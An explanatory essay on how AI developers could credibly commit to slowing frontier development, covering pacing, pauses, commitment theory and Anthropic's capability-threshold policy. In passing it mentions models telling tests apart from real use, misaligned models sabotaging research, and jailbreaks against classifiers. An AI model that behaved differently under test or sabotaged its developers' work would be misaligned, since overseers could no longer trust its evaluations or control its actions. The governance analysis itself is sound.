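# Commitments an AI developer can credibly make between full speed and stopping

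## How a frontier model is developed and where it can be slowed

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. As of late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build the leading ones. Developing one takes skilled labour, enormous amounts of data and computing power ("compute"), and hundreds of millions of dollars. A company worried about the dangers of its own models has options between full speed and stopping. It can promise to spend less compute on making models more capable, delay a training run, leave a new model unused for a while, or withhold it from the public. Each promise restricts only some stages of a model's life, and much of its value depends on which stages it leaves unrestricted.

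### The stages of a model's life

Work on a new model begins with small experiments, in which researchers try changes to the training method or data and keep those that help. These experiments are part of capability research, the work that makes models more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, use the term to include preparing data, training itself, and running existing models to support either. Their example company uses 64% of its compute for capability research and 19% for serving customers. The category has no sharp boundary, since some safety work also makes models more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, accept that no definition will match the real effect of every activity, and theirs deliberately errs towards counting too much.

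Pretraining comes next. The company feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or audio, and the model gradually learns the patterns in them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, a run takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. A run that big has a start date and a budget, so a company can promise to delay it or limit its size.

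Developers then refine the pretrained model in a stage usually called post-training. They train it further on chosen examples, or reward outputs that people prefer or that a computer can check, such as working code. Since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from this stage and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. A promise about only the size of pretraining runs therefore covers less of what improves models than it once would have.

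Developers alternate between later training and tests until the model meets their specifications. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that evaluations can also take place during the main training run, which would reveal threats earlier. A test result can trigger an if-then commitment, in which a company promises that if a model crosses a capability threshold (a stated level of dangerous ability), named safeguards will be in place or work will pause. Such a commitment depends on the quality of the test, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that results before release do not reliably predict real-world risk and that models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

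The company then starts using the model itself, often before anyone outside has access. Staff can use it to help build the next model by writing code, filtering data and running experiments. This loop, in which AI models help to build more capable models that can then do the same, is called recursive self-improvement (RSI). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, argues that RSI comes in degrees. At one end is the mundane help that AI companies have had from their models for years, such as making the arithmetic on their chips more efficient. At the other is "full RSI", in which models would build their successors with no human intervention or understanding. Amodei holds that AI cannot yet do this, and wants a line drawn somewhere in between. Amodei favours a waiting period, a fixed time after training during which a new model may not help to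 improve later ones. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts and policy proposals about AI, finds the idea promising in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026).

Outsiders usually first see the model after this. The company may give a few customers or testers limited access before opening the model to everyone in a general release. In both cases the model can stay on the company's servers, where the company can add filters or withdraw it. Release still passes some capability to rivals through distillation, in which another developer trains its own model on the stronger model's outputs. *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, predicts that a slowdown in the United States would slow China too, partly because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil from.

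Some developers go further and publish the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that make up the model. Anyone can then download the model, run it without the developer seeing how it is used, and remove its safeguards more easily. Nobody can recall it, and versions become difficult to trace as they spread. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) moves part of the decision to before training, because choices about data and scale cannot be changed once the weights are public.

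| Stage | Promise that could slow it | What it restrains | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small experiments | Compute cap: a ceiling on the share of the company's chips that goes to capability research | Experiments, data work, training and the internal running of models for these purposes | Serving customers, safety research, and whatever research fits under the ceiling |
| Pretraining | A delay before a training run, or a limit on its compute | The date or size of the next base model | Small experiments and the further training of existing models |
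| Later training | If-then commitment to stop training a model that crosses a capability threshold until safeguards are ready | Further growth in the abilities of that model | Models below the threshold, and dangerous abilities that the tests miss |
| Testing | A set of tests, perhaps by outsiders, that a model must pass before it moves on | The step from training to use | Work on other models while the tests run |
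| Internal use | Waiting period | The new model's help in building later models | The same research with older models, and other uses of the new one |
| Limited access | Staged release: access in steps, with checks between them | The number and kind of outside users at each step | Internal use and work on the successor |
| General release | Release hold: keeping a finished model from the public until a condition is met | Public use, and distillation by rivals | Everything inside the company |
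| Release of the weights | A promise to keep the weights private, or to publish them only after stated tests | Copying and modification by outsiders | Access through the company's servers; after publication, no promise reaches the copies |

The promises near the bottom of the table protect the public from a finished model but do little to limit how the company uses it internally. A developer could hold a model back from release for a year and spend that year using it to build the next one.

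If a developer delays pretraining but continues its experiments, it accumulates unused improvements in method, which Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls a "software overhang". The delayed run can then use them all at once and produce a sudden jump in capability. Until then, someone could steal them. Lifland concludes that a slowdown has to cover experiments as well as large runs. This seems right, but Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, observes that research on algorithms is much harder to monitor or prevent than access to large amounts of compute. Each improvement in method also makes any compute that escapes the restraint more effective.

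### Pacing, a pause and a halt

Pacing means deliberately delaying the date at which models of a given capability are developed, without halting development. Some writers use the word more broadly than others. Lifland's definition covers any intervention that delays that date, so Lifland and colleagues include a temporary pause among their options for pacing. Amodei (2026) uses the word more narrowly in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress" and is meant to give companies time to make their models safe and outside evaluators time to confirm that they are.

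In a pause, a company stops a defined part of its capability work and sets a date or condition for restarting. A halt has no plan to restart. Geoffrey Irving's *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) allows for a pause that stops only frontier training runs or one that also stops small-scale capability research. Staff would move to safety work and products, and training would resume if other companies did not follow.

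Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes "red-lighting", which is halting further progress, from "green-lighting", which is approving the next step once it is safe enough. Carlsmith mainly has international agreements in mind, but a single company that pauses faces the same problem on a smaller scale, because red-lighting only stops the work and the company also has to know what would let it resume.

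None of these labels determines how long a commitment would delay dangerous capabilities. Pausing training runs for a few weeks while experiments continue could cause less delay than a strict limit on research compute that never stops any work outright.

Some critics think that slowing by any amount is the wrong remedy. Olle Häggström, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), compares the industry to a driver in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, for whom the only sane choice is to stop. He likened Amodei's September proposal to slowing from 90 km/h to 50, then changed the 50 to 85 after the November essay put numbers to the proposal. The comparison assumes that driving slowly gives no better view of the edge, which Amodei disputes. He argues that extra time would have been of little use in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach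 researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. Current models, he says, provide rich evidence of what goes wrong, and another year or two to study them could greatly reduce the risk. Whether slowing helps therefore depends on what the developer does with the time.

### Conditions, inputs and safeguards

Lifland's November 2026 framework separates proposals by what sets them off and by what they demand.

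An unconditional promise applies the same measure throughout. Lifland's example is capping capability research at 10% of a company's compute for the whole period of rapid AI progress. A conditional promise takes effect only if a specified event occurs, such as a model crossing a capability threshold or a risk assessment coming out badly. Under a conditional rule, one company may have to slow while its rival carries on, and the same company may have to slow one week and not the next. An intermediate kind of promise lets a company adjust its pace by judgement as events unfold, without fixing the rule beforehand. An outsider would struggle to show that a company had broken such a promise.

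The argument for conditional limits is that they target the danger directly. Lifland and colleagues imagine a rule barring companies from causing more than a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month. Companies would then have a reason to choose safer methods even if these were a tenth as efficient, and could move faster when they had strong evidence of safety. Lifland and colleagues regard something like this as the ideal, if regulators could run it well, but they concede that risk estimates are subjective, which leaves room for incompetence or bad faith. An unconditional cap avoids the argument about how dangerous a model is, but slows safe work along with unsafe work. Amodei leans towards blocking models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland prefers the cap for now, largely because risk assessment is too immature to keep such decisions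 from becoming contested judgement calls.

Lifland also distinguishes limits on inputs from required safeguards. The inputs to capability research are compute and labour, whether human or automated. A compute cap limits compute, and a waiting period limits automated labour by keeping the newest model out of the research. A safeguard is a measure that makes development safer, such as avoiding "neuralese", a form of machine reasoning that people cannot read. Requiring a safeguard slows progress only if it makes the work less efficient or the company has not yet put it in place.

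A company's promise of certain safeguards has force only if something stops until they are finished, for instance all training runs above a certain size. That is a limit on inputs, so the two kinds of promise overlap. Lifland finds the same structure in every safeguard proposal the AI Futures Project has seriously considered. Someone therefore has to be able to tell whether a company is secretly doing the forbidden work, so Lifland would begin with audited reports of how each company divides its compute.

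### Why the middle ground matters in late 2026

AI models used inside developers are already speeding up AI research. The best outside measurement of this so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had extensive access to the company. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so other researchers cannot check how METR reached its estimate. If the central figure is right, a three-month delay now holds back as much progress as six months of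 work used to produce, which makes delay more valuable for safety and more expensive for the company that accepts it.

Waiting puts a developer at a real disadvantage because the leaders are so close. On a composite capability index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) published on 27 October, Anthropic's best model scored 58, OpenAI's 57 and Google's 50. Points do not convert neatly into months, but with one point between the top two, a company that waits even a few months while its rivals continue could plausibly lose its place.

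Amodei proposes slowing down without stopping. In the November essay, Amodei calls a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that it can be built safely. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise, which is a conditional promise that depends on the company's own belief.

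The AI Futures Project wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious about an international agreement. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, it would want development to resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. The project and Amodei disagree because they have different guesses about how long safety will take. Amodei hopes that an extra year or two would help a great deal. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China could cover. Even so, Lifland supports Amodei's proposals for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the companies, and objects to the suggested waiting period of 60 to 90 days mainly because it is too short.

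## What makes a developer's promise credible

A waiting period slows a developer only if the developer keeps its promise to wait. The developer makes that promise well before it has to wait, but must keep it when it has a finished model and a rival is about to release one just as good. Economists and political theorists studied this problem long before AI companies existed, and their tools apply here with little change.

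### Commitments, intentions, forecasts and goals

Most statements companies make about their future conduct commit them to very little. A forecast is what the company expects, for instance that testing will take four months. If testing takes two, the company was wrong but has not broken a promise. An intention is what the company currently plans to do. Amodei expressed one when he said Anthropic would stop if it lost its belief in safe AI. A goal is a result the company will try to achieve but may miss in good faith. In its safety policy of February 2026, Anthropic describes the items on its published roadmap as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". A goal can still have some force. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the company also accepts that falling short would "reflect poorly" on it.

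A commitment limits what a company can do later. Verbeek (2007) sets out the social theorist Jon Elster's strict definition, in which an agent commits herself by acting now to remove at least one option she would otherwise have had later, without adding any new ones. Elster sets this strict requirement because he doubts that anyone can choose against their preferences of the moment by resolve alone.

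Hardly any corporate promise would be credible if a credible promise had to be impossible to break. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, writes of an "irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice", but one of his main examples leaves every option physically open. A buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000 wants the seller to believe that $16,000 is the most the buyer will pay. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 on paying any more than that. The buyer can still pay more than $16,000, but the house would then cost over $21,000 in total, so the refusal to go higher is no longer a bluff.

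AI developers can break nearly all of their commitments, but would face a penalty for doing so. A promise is a commitment to the extent that breaking it would leave the company worse off than if it had never promised. It is credible if the people who rely on it can see this.

### Why a promise worth making may not be worth keeping

In the standard illustration, from the *Odyssey*, Ulysses knows that the Sirens' song will make him steer towards them, so he orders his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begs for release. Elster based the title essay of *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) on the episode, and in the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to a later book, Elster (2009) calls that essay a discussion of "precommitment or self-binding". Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. The same captain gives the order and later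 begs for release. A developer's staff would face this puzzle if the chief executive who signed a pledge argued two years later that it no longer made sense.

Ulysses changes his mind when he hears the song, but *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that the same problem arises even if nobody's wishes change and everybody thinks far ahead. Economists call it time inconsistency, which means that the best plan at the outset is no longer the best choice when the time comes to carry it out. Suppose a government wants no houses on a flood plain. If people were sure that it would never build dams there, they would live elsewhere. But they know that once enough houses stand on the plain, protecting them will be worth the money. So they build the houses, and the government builds the dams. A law against building on the plain would have prevented both the houses and the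 dams.

Their two-period model shows the cause. A policymaker sets one policy now, π₁, and another later, π₂. The public makes a decision in each period, x₁ and x₂, and x₁ depends on what people expect π₂ to be. By the second period, x₁ has already been made, so a policymaker choosing the best π₂ at that point takes it as given. A policymaker choosing the best plan at the start would also have considered how π₂ affects x₁ through expectations. The two choices of π₂ are the same only if expectations of π₂ have no effect on x₁, or if x₁ has no effect on the policymaker's goals.

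Suppose a developer promises in 2026 to honour a hold in 2028. Because people expect it to keep the promise, a researcher might take a job there, or a legislator might leave a bill unwritten. By 2028 the company has had these benefits, and only the disadvantages of the hold remain. Its leaders may then prefer to break the promise, even if they are as careful as before. If outsiders foresee this, they will not respond to the promise in the first place, so a company that sincerely wants to be believed has its own reason to look for a way to make the promise hard to break. Schelling makes the same point about the legal "right" of corporations to be sued, since a company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money.

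A company may also break a promise for an innocent reason. It may have learned, for example, that a rule it wrote in 2023 protects against the wrong danger. From outside, this can look very much like giving in to the temptation the promise was meant to guard against.

### When a self-interested company keeps its word

Suppose, for now, that a company cares only about money and treats a gamble as worth its average outcome. Let G be what it gains by breaking a promise, p the chance that outsiders catch and prove the breach, and C what the company then loses. If it keeps the promise, it forgoes G. If it breaks the promise, it gains G and loses p × C on average. So it keeps the promise only if

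p × C ≥ G

or, put another way, only if the penalty is at least G divided by p.

In a hypothetical example, a company promises to hold back a model, and keeping the promise costs it $2 billion in lost business. If cheating has an even chance of being detected, the penalty must be at least $4 billion to deter it. With a $3 billion penalty, the company would pay $1.5 billion on average but keep $2 billion in business, so cheating would leave it $500 million ahead. If the chance of detection falls to one in ten, the penalty must be at least $20 billion, which few courts or customers could inflict. Better detection is often a cheaper way to make a promise credible than a larger penalty.

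G, the gain from breaking the promise, also changes over time. It may be 2 billion dollars when the company makes the promise and 10 billion when the company has to slow down, because by then the model is better than anyone expected and a rival is a month behind. The same even chance of detection then requires a penalty of 20 billion. Keeping a promise to slow down costs the company most in a close race, which is also when outsiders most want the company to keep it.

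### What the calculation leaves out

Companies deal with the same governments, customers and recruits repeatedly. Schelling thought that many agreements last only because each side values future dealings above the gain from cheating once. Suppose a good reputation is worth 1.5 billion dollars a year to a developer, and a proven breach would ruin it for four years. Ignoring interest, C, the loss from a proven breach, is 6 billion dollars, and an even chance of detection is enough to protect the 2 billion dollar hold. But if the developer thinks the race will be over within a year, C drops to 1.5 billion and the same chance of detection is no longer enough. Reputation therefore restrains people less when they expect AI to transform the world very soon, as the leaders of AI companies do.

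Schelling suggests that parties who don't trust each other divide a large bargain into small ones. Two parties who would not each risk a million dollars at once can contribute it in small instalments, so that neither has much to lose at any point. A developer could likewise build a record with short holds before promising long ones. But a record of keeping two-week holds would not be enough to show that the developer would keep a year-long one, because it would gain much more by breaking the longer promise.

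Staff affect both sides of the inequality. Engineers who joined because of a promise may leave if the company drops it, which raises C, and they may tell outsiders about a secret breach, which raises p. But they may also own shares that rise if the company wins. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post about Anthropic, urges the company's employees to ask whether their leaders would keep promises to them if doing so meant falling behind in the race.

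Leaders' own values can also make a company keep its word, even without a penalty for breaking it, but outsiders cannot inspect those values and a new chief executive may not share them. Constantin (2026), in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*, reports nine decisions that Amodei says hurt Anthropic commercially and made AI safer. The largest was to keep its Mythos-class models from general release from February to June 2026 while it strengthened safeguards against cyberattacks. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", Amodei wrote. If so, the company gave up more than a simple profit calculation would suggest. This is the company's own account of its motives, however, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers its record mixed. His *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) credits the company with making substantial sacrifices to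 act well on some occasions and calls it deeply disappointing on others.

A large penalty can also do damage if the developer judges for itself whether the trigger has gone off, because it gives the developer more reason to judge leniently, and outsiders may never learn that there was a breach to punish. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026), writing in a personal capacity about work at Anthropic, describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the capabilities that would have forced the company to pause, though Karnofsky does not think the company made unreasonable calls.

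### Five tests for a promise

These considerations suggest five questions to ask of any promise to slow down.

1. Is the trigger specific? Schelling advises leaving as little room as possible for discretion, because when the moment comes both sides may prefer to pretend that nobody has crossed the line. In 1950 the American agency running the Marshall Plan announced that it would give more aid to countries with especially sound policies. It had not fixed the base amounts, so nobody could have told afterwards whether it had added anything, and few found the plan believable.
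2. Can outsiders observe compliance? If they cannot see the thing they care about, the promise may have to refer to something nearby that they can see. Firms pay sales staff by sales, since they cannot measure effort. A developer's progress in research is hard to see, but its use of chips leaves records.
3. What does breach cost? The answer should name who would impose the cost and why they would go through with it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that supervisors sit inside banks because governments require it, with the threat of heavy fines behind them, and doubts that the arrangement would work without that force.
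4. Who can amend the promise, and with what notice? The seller in Schelling's example could pay the third party a modest sum to cancel the buyer's bet. Whoever can release a company from its promise becomes the person to persuade, and if that is the company's own board, the persuading may not take long.
5. Does the promise bind before or after the danger arises? A ban on building in the flood plain works before there are any houses to protect. Schelling would threaten a man who means to kick a dog with a modest punishment for each step towards it. A promise that takes effect only once a dangerous model exists has to work when the company has already paid for the model and has most to gain from using it.

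Two invented promises illustrate the questions. Company A says: "We will not train or release models whose risks are unacceptable, and we will slow down if safety requires it." Company B says: "Until the end of 2028, we will wait 90 days after each training run above 10²⁷ operations before starting another. An outside auditor will read our chip records and publish the result every month. If we break this promise, a trustee will give $5 billion of our money to charity. We can change these terms only with the auditor's consent and twelve months' public notice."

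| Test | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Specific trigger | No: "unacceptable" can mean anything | Yes: a number of operations and a number of days |
| Observable compliance | No: outsiders see neither the risk nor the company's reasoning | Largely: the auditor sees the recorded use of chips |
| Cost of breach | Embarrassment, if critics can show that there was a breach | 5 billion dollars, plus embarrassment |
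| Amendment | By management, at any time | With the auditor's consent and a year's notice |
| Timing | Mostly after the danger appears | Before the next large model exists |

Company B's promise is much more credible than Company A's, and the condition above gives a rough idea of how far to trust it. If the auditor would catch four out of five breaches, a breach costs the company $4 billion on average, so the promise should hold as long as a 90-day wait costs less than that. If the wait would cost $6 billion, a purely self-interested company would start the run and risk the money. It might also get around the promise by splitting one run into two smaller ones or renting chips whose records the auditor never sees. The promise may also address the wrong problem, since a 90-day wait does nothing about a dangerous model that the company already has. Company A could act more safely than Company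 B if its leaders mean what they say, but outsiders can't know that in advance.

### Whether an amendable promise is a commitment at all

Most promises by AI developers are voluntary, and the developer can rewrite them. Sceptics conclude that they are not commitments, because a company will keep such a promise while it is convenient and amend it when it isn't, and so do what it would have done anyway. After Anthropic rewrote its main safety pledge in February 2026, Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that "there are no commitments, only statements of intent". Karpf expects Amodei's pacing proposals to be open to revision whenever they get in Anthropic's way. On Elster's definition the sceptics are right, because a promise that its maker can cancel removes none of the maker's options.

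A promise that a developer can amend may still bind it, because amending the promise can damage its reputation. Schelling called pledging one's reputation a potent means of commitment, and sometimes the only one, provided that both the promise and the outcome are public. Karnofsky, who helped design the early safety frameworks in 2023, says they relied on companies' wish to avoid the embarrassment of missing their own standards. Karnofsky credits Anthropic's policy with a partial success, though one that may not have been worth all the effort. The company made its models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, which required cooperation from many busy departments, and Karnofsky thinks it would not have managed this without something like the policy. Even Mowshowitz thinks that treating a breach of the old promises as a serious matter was very good for safety.

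The condition can cover both views if we add a term. Let A be what the company loses by openly amending its promise. The company can keep the promise and forgo G, break it secretly and risk p × C, or amend it and lose A. It will keep the promise only if G exceeds neither p × C nor A. An amendable promise is therefore still a real commitment, but only while keeping it costs no more than amending it. Suppose a secret breach would cost 5 billion dollars on average and an open amendment only 1 billion. The company will then amend the promise rather than give up 2 billion for a hold, and it never incurs the larger penalty for cheating.

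How much a developer loses by revising a promise depends largely on how the public reacts. Schelling noted that a party who backs down needs an excuse, preferably a reinterpretation of the original commitment that the other side will accept. Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits, because AI changes fast and a rigid promise can tie a company to something that does not help safety. Mowshowitz agrees that some promises are worth breaking but would hold the company to account even then. I think Mowshowitz has the stronger argument about credibility.

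If a company could avoid the penalty for breaking its promise by giving a good enough reason, every company would offer one, and outsiders would rarely know enough to reject it.

### The race to the top

Amodei argues that good practices can spread through competition, without enforcement, in a "race to the top." A frontier company adopts a responsible practice and shows that it is workable. It publishes its safety methods, which others can copy, and its risk analyses, which help the public oversee the industry. Some people then choose to work there because of the practice. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they did so, and says that after a few have, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. If he is right, keeping a promise attracts talent and business, which reduces the gain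 from breaking it.

Amodei admits that the leading company does the most to raise other companies' standards, but also speeds up the whole field by leading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic therefore sets off two races, one towards better practices and one towards superintelligence, and that this is a poor trade if even the best practices are inadequate. He also suspects that some job candidates praise a practice because they want to be hired, which would mislead rivals about how much it matters. So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, objects that a company that justifies building superintelligence by being safer than its competitors has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that force the choice.

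The evidence that the race has worked is suggestive at best. Rival developers now have similar safety frameworks, but Dubach's *Two Anthropics* observes that regulatory pressure on all of them could explain this equally well. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) considers the company's strategy deeply flawed but grants that it has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. Competition can also discourage safety measures. Amodei says rivals sometimes use the strictness of Anthropic's biological safeguards as a selling point against it.

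Even if the argument is right about safeguards and published reports, it may not extend to slowing down. A rival gives up little by copying a safety method, but copying a three-month hold means giving up three months that it could have used to gain on the developer that paused. Karnofsky believes some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a pause by the leader as "an opportunity rather than a warning".

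## How pauses tied to capability thresholds work

An if-then commitment places no burden on a company until one of its models becomes dangerous, which helps explain why so many companies have made one. Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind in September 2023. According to GovAI, 11 other companies had adopted similar frameworks by March 2026, many of them based on Anthropic's. But the commitment has no effect unless somebody notices that a model has become dangerous and is willing to say so.

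### From a danger to a stop

The company starts by naming a danger and working out how a model could contribute to it. Specialists call this account of who would do what, and how, a threat model. It has to be specific, because "biological weapons" is too broad to test for. A model could help a science graduate who lacks practical know-how without helping a well-funded laboratory that lacks one rare specialist, or the reverse.

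The company then sets a threshold and chooses tests that should give warning before a model reaches it. The warning has to come early because models keep improving between tests. According to the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company at first measured this growth in "effective compute", which counts better training methods as well as more computing power, so three times the compute used three times as efficiently is a ninefold increase. Anthropic wanted its tests to give warning while a model was still a factor of six below the threshold, and it tested again at every fourfold increase. A model that only just avoided the warning could therefore grow fourfold before the next test and still need another 1.5-fold increase (6 ÷ 4) to reach the threshold.

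In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the factor-of-six margin, and that its techniques could not predict such a margin with confidence. From October 2024 it instead required an affirmative case that a model was far enough below the threshold. This shifted the burden of proof, because the company could previously wait until a test placed a model above it.

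The company also has to state which safeguards it will need at the threshold and which activities it will stop if they are missing. Withholding release keeps a model away from outsiders who would misuse it, but preventing a model from sabotaging the company's own research requires restricting internal use. If the danger is that spies will steal the model, the company may have to stop training it, because even a stored model can be stolen. Anthropic's original promise covered both development and deployment, but the company dropped it in February 2026.

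### An example: help with biological weapons

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if it could do the work of one of the few hundred leading specialists in the field, because the scarcity of their expertise is now the main obstacle to new weapons of this kind. For the higher threshold, Anthropic has in mind a team that includes recent PhDs and has millions of dollars, and an outcome at least as bad as COVID-19.

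Suppose a company tests a new model against the lower threshold (the numbers are invented). It recruits 100 science graduates and asks them to plan a harmless procedure that resembles a step in making a weapon. Half may use only the internet. The others also get a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests, because the company wants to know what a thief or a determined user could get out of it. Experts find that the internet-only group got 20% of the critical steps right and the model group got 45%. The company had set its warning line at 40%, so it treats the model as having reached the threshold, even though the test has not shown that any of the graduates could carry out their plans in a laboratory.

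The company now needs safeguards. Anthropic's current set, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), includes classifiers (separate models that check requests and answers for dangerous content), exemptions for trusted users, a continuing search for jailbreaks (ways of tricking the model past its safeguards), and security against theft. These safeguards must be tested too. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company has built an automated system that looks for jailbreaks in its biological weapons classifiers. Anthropic compared the system with the outside hackers it had paid to do the same between April and September 2026, and in October it declared that it had met its goal of matching or beating them.

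If the hackers in the invented case still find two ways past the classifiers, a strict if-then commitment requires the company to delay the release until it has blocked both.

Under Anthropic's present rules, people would decide case by case whether to pause. Internal experts draft a risk report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the report is adequate and whether to go ahead. Afterwards, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. The board and the Trust have to approve the decision only when it depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose much of the risk.

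### What Anthropic now promises at each threshold

The version of the policy that took effect on 8 July 2026 has four thresholds. For each, Anthropic lists what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do and, separately, what it thinks every developer should do. In the third row, a "misaligned" model is one with goals its developers did not intend.

| Threshold | What a model could do | What Anthropic plans to do regardless | What it recommends for the whole industry |
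|---|---|---|---|
| Known kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training | Keep its ASL-3 protections or better ones | A strong argument that neither use nor theft of the model makes a catastrophe by individuals or small teams much likelier |
| New kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Replace scarce, world-class expertise | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on the likeliest routes to a weapon | The same argument, holding even against well-resourced attackers |
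| Misaligned models in high-stakes settings | Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier | Publish what it knows of its models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring, and the level of risk | A strong argument that the models will not do this |
| Automated research | Replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Log and analyse its internal AI development, assess its models' alignment, pursue ambitious security projects and publish the findings | A strong argument that covers hostile states, the company's own insiders and the models themselves |

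Crossing a threshold does not by itself stop anything, so the table has no column for what stops. Anthropic writes that it "will" maintain protections and publish reports, but that it "will delay" development and deployment in only two situations, both of which depend on how its competitors are doing. Otherwise it "would strongly consider" a pause. In April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but any company is free to do that. GovAI adds that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it could not maintain the protections it has promised unconditionally.

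None of the four thresholds concerns cyberattacks, yet Anthropic delayed the general release of its Mythos-class models because of that danger. The delay reflects well on the company's judgement in this instance, but no threshold required it. An outsider reading the policy could not have predicted the delay, or accused Anthropic of breaking a promise if it had released the models.

### Thresholds that nobody can locate

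The threshold for automated research shows how hard it is to turn a worry into a definition. One way to cross it is through faster progress, which requires that AI capabilities be improving at twice the normal rate or that Anthropic expect them to. Anthropic explains that if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the pace means 81-fold growth, or two normal years of growth in one. The pace must be double both what the company would otherwise have expected and the fastest it has sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Automation must also plausibly be a substantial cause of the faster progress, as opposed to, say, more chips or more staff.

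Applying the threshold therefore requires an estimate of how fast the field would have moved without AI's help, which nobody can observe. Anthropic revised the wording in April 2026 and again in July, and concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July revision addressed a case in which AI greatly speeds up research while other sources of progress run out, so the overall pace stays flat. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because the flat trend might continue. The decision makes sense if the aim is to catch the start of runaway progress, but it also means that a company could come to rely on AI for most of its research without meeting the threshold.

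In November 2026 Anthropic applied the definition twice in two days. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes a document of 9 November in which the company judged that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day the company told investors that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about where the research is going. But this leaves outsiders with little to check, because they can examine a released model but not a company's expectations.

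Using its own baseline, METR estimated the speed-up at Anthropic at between 1.3 and 3 times. This did not settle the question either, because on any baseline a range that wide cannot show whether progress has passed a threshold of two times. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These findings are consistent, because a model can have a worrying ability in circumstances where it is unlikely to cause a disaster.

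### Tests that cannot settle the question

Testing was easy when models were weak. A model that fails simple questions about virology will not help anyone build a weapon, so a quick test can rule out the danger. But if a model answers them correctly, it might still be useless in a laboratory. To find out, the company needs slower and more realistic tests, though it can never run a fully realistic test for weapons.

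Anthropic has had this problem with research ability too. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, which was roughly the ability to do a junior researcher's job. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". So it had decided to write a sabotage risk report for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not it had crossed the threshold.

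When nobody can show that a model is still below a capability threshold, it is sensible to act as if the model has crossed it, provided the duty is to write a report. This policy is much harder to follow when the duty is to stop work, because every ambiguous result then delays the company by months. The prospect of delay creates pressure to judge leniently. Karnofsky described this pressure, and GovAI reports that Anthropic gave it as one of its reasons for rewriting its policy.

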